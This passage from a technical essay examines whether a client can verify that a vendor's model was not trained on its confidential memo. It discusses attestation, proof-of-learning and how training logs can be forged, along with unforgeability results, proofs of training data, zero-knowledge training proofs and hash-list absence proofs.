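But a hash identifies a file without describing its contents. If the vendor had fine-tuned those weights on B's memo, an attested server would reveal the 3 percent break-up fee to A and then delete A's question, and the vendor would still have kept every promise about the server's software. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), written when Apple announced the service, makes the related point that a service can answer requests without leaving a trace but probably can't train a model that way, because training retains data. To learn whether the memo is in the weights, B would need evidence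 about how the vendor produced them.

### The same weights from different documents

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights can't supply that evidence in this way, because showing that the vendor could have obtained them without B's memo would prove nothing.

Models normally learn from small batches of records. For each record, the computer works out a gradient, the direction and amount by which the weights should change, and then applies only the average:

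$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i.$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $g_i$ for the gradient from record $i$, $b$ for the number of records in the batch and $\eta$ for the step size. For example, a model might have a single weight of 1.0 and be trained with a step size of 0.1.

| Batch | Gradients | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's memo and a lease | 2 and 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
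| Two public contracts | 3 and 5 | 4 | 0.6 |

Nobody can tell from the 0.6 which batch the vendor used. Real models have far more weights, so an exact match is much harder to find, but large batches bring close ones within reach. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single record's gradient, the average over a random batch differs from the overall mean by $r$ or more with probability at most

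$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and batches of 1,000, at least 90 percent of batches lie within 0.1 of the mean, and any two of those are at most 0.2 apart. Larger batches lie even closer to the mean.

A vendor could use this to fake a training record. Jia and colleagues had earlier proposed proof-of-learning, a log of saved weights, the batches used between them and the training settings. A verifier starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next set and compares the results. Rounding differs between machines, so the verifier accepts any result within a small tolerance. A vendor that had trained on B's memo could replace each batch containing the memo with a similar one without it, and leave the saved weights unchanged. The altered log would pass, even though the model had been trained on the memo.

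Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a sample of training steps, they drew random replacement batches without the record in question and picked the one whose resulting weights were closest to the genuine ones. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth even when the replacements had to come from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

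"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that when a vendor says it has removed a record, the only claim an auditor can check is that the vendor ran a certain algorithm.

### How far near matches carry the argument

These distances look tiny, but so is the effect of one record. With 1,000 records in a batch and the step size of 0.01 used in the experiment, a record whose gradient has length 1 moves the weights by

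$$\frac{0.01\times 1}{1000}=0.00001.$$

A verifier with a tolerance of one ten-thousandth would not detect it if that contribution were missing. The forgery succeeds partly because the check is too coarse to detect what B wants to know about. A fact in B's memo can still end up in the weights, because many of these small contributions add up when the memo recurs in training.

The verifier also restarts every check from the vendor's saved weights, so the errors don't accumulate in the log as they would if the vendor really trained on the replacement batches. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection. It gives conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same step, and every saved copy sampled met them, including copies that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. It also reports that small errors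 grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

A verifier who requires exact agreement could therefore catch this kind of forgery, if the vendor's hardware and software round every calculation the same way each time. Thudi and colleagues assumed that no verifier could require this, though they acknowledged that some checks might defeat their attack. This objection weakens their case against training logs, but a verifier still can't judge by the final weights alone, because the log is needed to know which step to repeat.

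The argument also does not weaken the canary test. To fake the log, the vendor chooses replacement batches that imitate a training step computed from B's memo, so the choice depends on the memo. If B had written 4 percent instead of 3, the genuine weights would have been different and the vendor would have needed different replacements. A canary that the model ranks first is therefore still excellent evidence that B's files influenced training, even if the log lists only innocent-looking batches.

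Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on the training history by defining unlearning in terms of a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also treats comparison with a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and replaces it with a statistical test of whether the outputs are independent of the information to be removed. This is closer to what B cares about, since B would not mind a model that had seen the memo but revealed nothing about it. But an auditor would have to estimate independence from a sample of outputs, and like any other outside test, this can miss a rare leak.

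### Records that a vendor can't easily fake

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to expose people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief has no training log and would find it hard to invent one, but a vendor that wants to hide B's memo already has a genuine log and needs to change only a few entries.

Repeating every step also takes about as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would normally check a sample. Suppose the log has 1,000 intervals, the vendor altered 16 of them, and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random. This takes 2 percent of the original computation and has a 28 percent chance of including an altered interval. If the vendor altered only one interval, the chance is 2 percent.

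In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of their tools requires the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its random choices, so that the trainer has less room to pick convenient choices afterwards.

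Another tool uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier compares copies of the model saved before and after a training interval. If the log lists two public contracts but the model trained on B's memo instead, the later copy should not show the expected improvement in predicting those contracts. In experiments with language models as small as GPT-2, these checks caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning. They are better at detecting the omission of a listed document than the addition of a short unlisted one, because the verifier has no copy of the unlisted document to test.

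A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a vendor prove that it computed a model correctly from a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the dataset and without anyone having to repeat the training steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2024, presents such a system, Kaizen. For an image model with 10 million parameters and batches of 16, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step, and checking it took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and a model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times larger.

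Attestation could do the same job with far less computation, but it requires trusting the hardware. The vendor would put its training program in a public log, as Apple does with its server software, and run it on attested machines. The program would hash every document it reads and sign a statement containing the hashes, the starting weights and the finished weights. A server that later attests to the same finished weights would link A's answer to that training run. A policy layer could then apply the all-documents rule to a list generated by the attested program rather than one written by the vendor.

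### Proving that nothing else went in

Such a list can be used to prove that an item is absent. The program sorts the hashes and commits to the whole list. To show that the memo is missing, the vendor reveals two neighbouring entries, one lower than the memo's hash and one higher. If the hashes were only two digits long, the neighbours 17 and 42 would show that a memo with hash 29 is not on the list.

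This works only if the list is complete, so the auditor has to establish from the training program's code that it cannot read data without recording it. The errors in Meta's service are a warning, because a settings file loaded after the measurement could bring in training data as easily as it could bring in a malicious program.

The record must also cover the starting weights, which the all-documents rule and separate adapters leave unchecked. The chain of statements would have to go back either to random weights that the vendor could not choose freely or to a base model whose training B is willing to trust.

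Even a complete chain can miss information that entered in another form. A hash matches only exact copies, so removing one comma from the memo changes its hash. The vendor could also train a first model on B's files, have it write practice contracts, and use those in a second, fully attested run. The list for that run would contain none of B's documents. Thudi and colleagues describe a version of this problem. They write that verifiable computing can show which records went into a calculation but doesn't stop a vendor from using the forbidden records to choose the permitted ones. They suggest restricting where training data may come from.

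For B, that would require a signed origin for every document, including software-generated ones, and attested programs at every stage that could have read B's files. It is harder to account for what people do. If an employee types a remembered figure into a sample contract, as an expert reviewer could in Copilot Tuning, the record will correctly list a new document by that employee but won't show where the figure came from.
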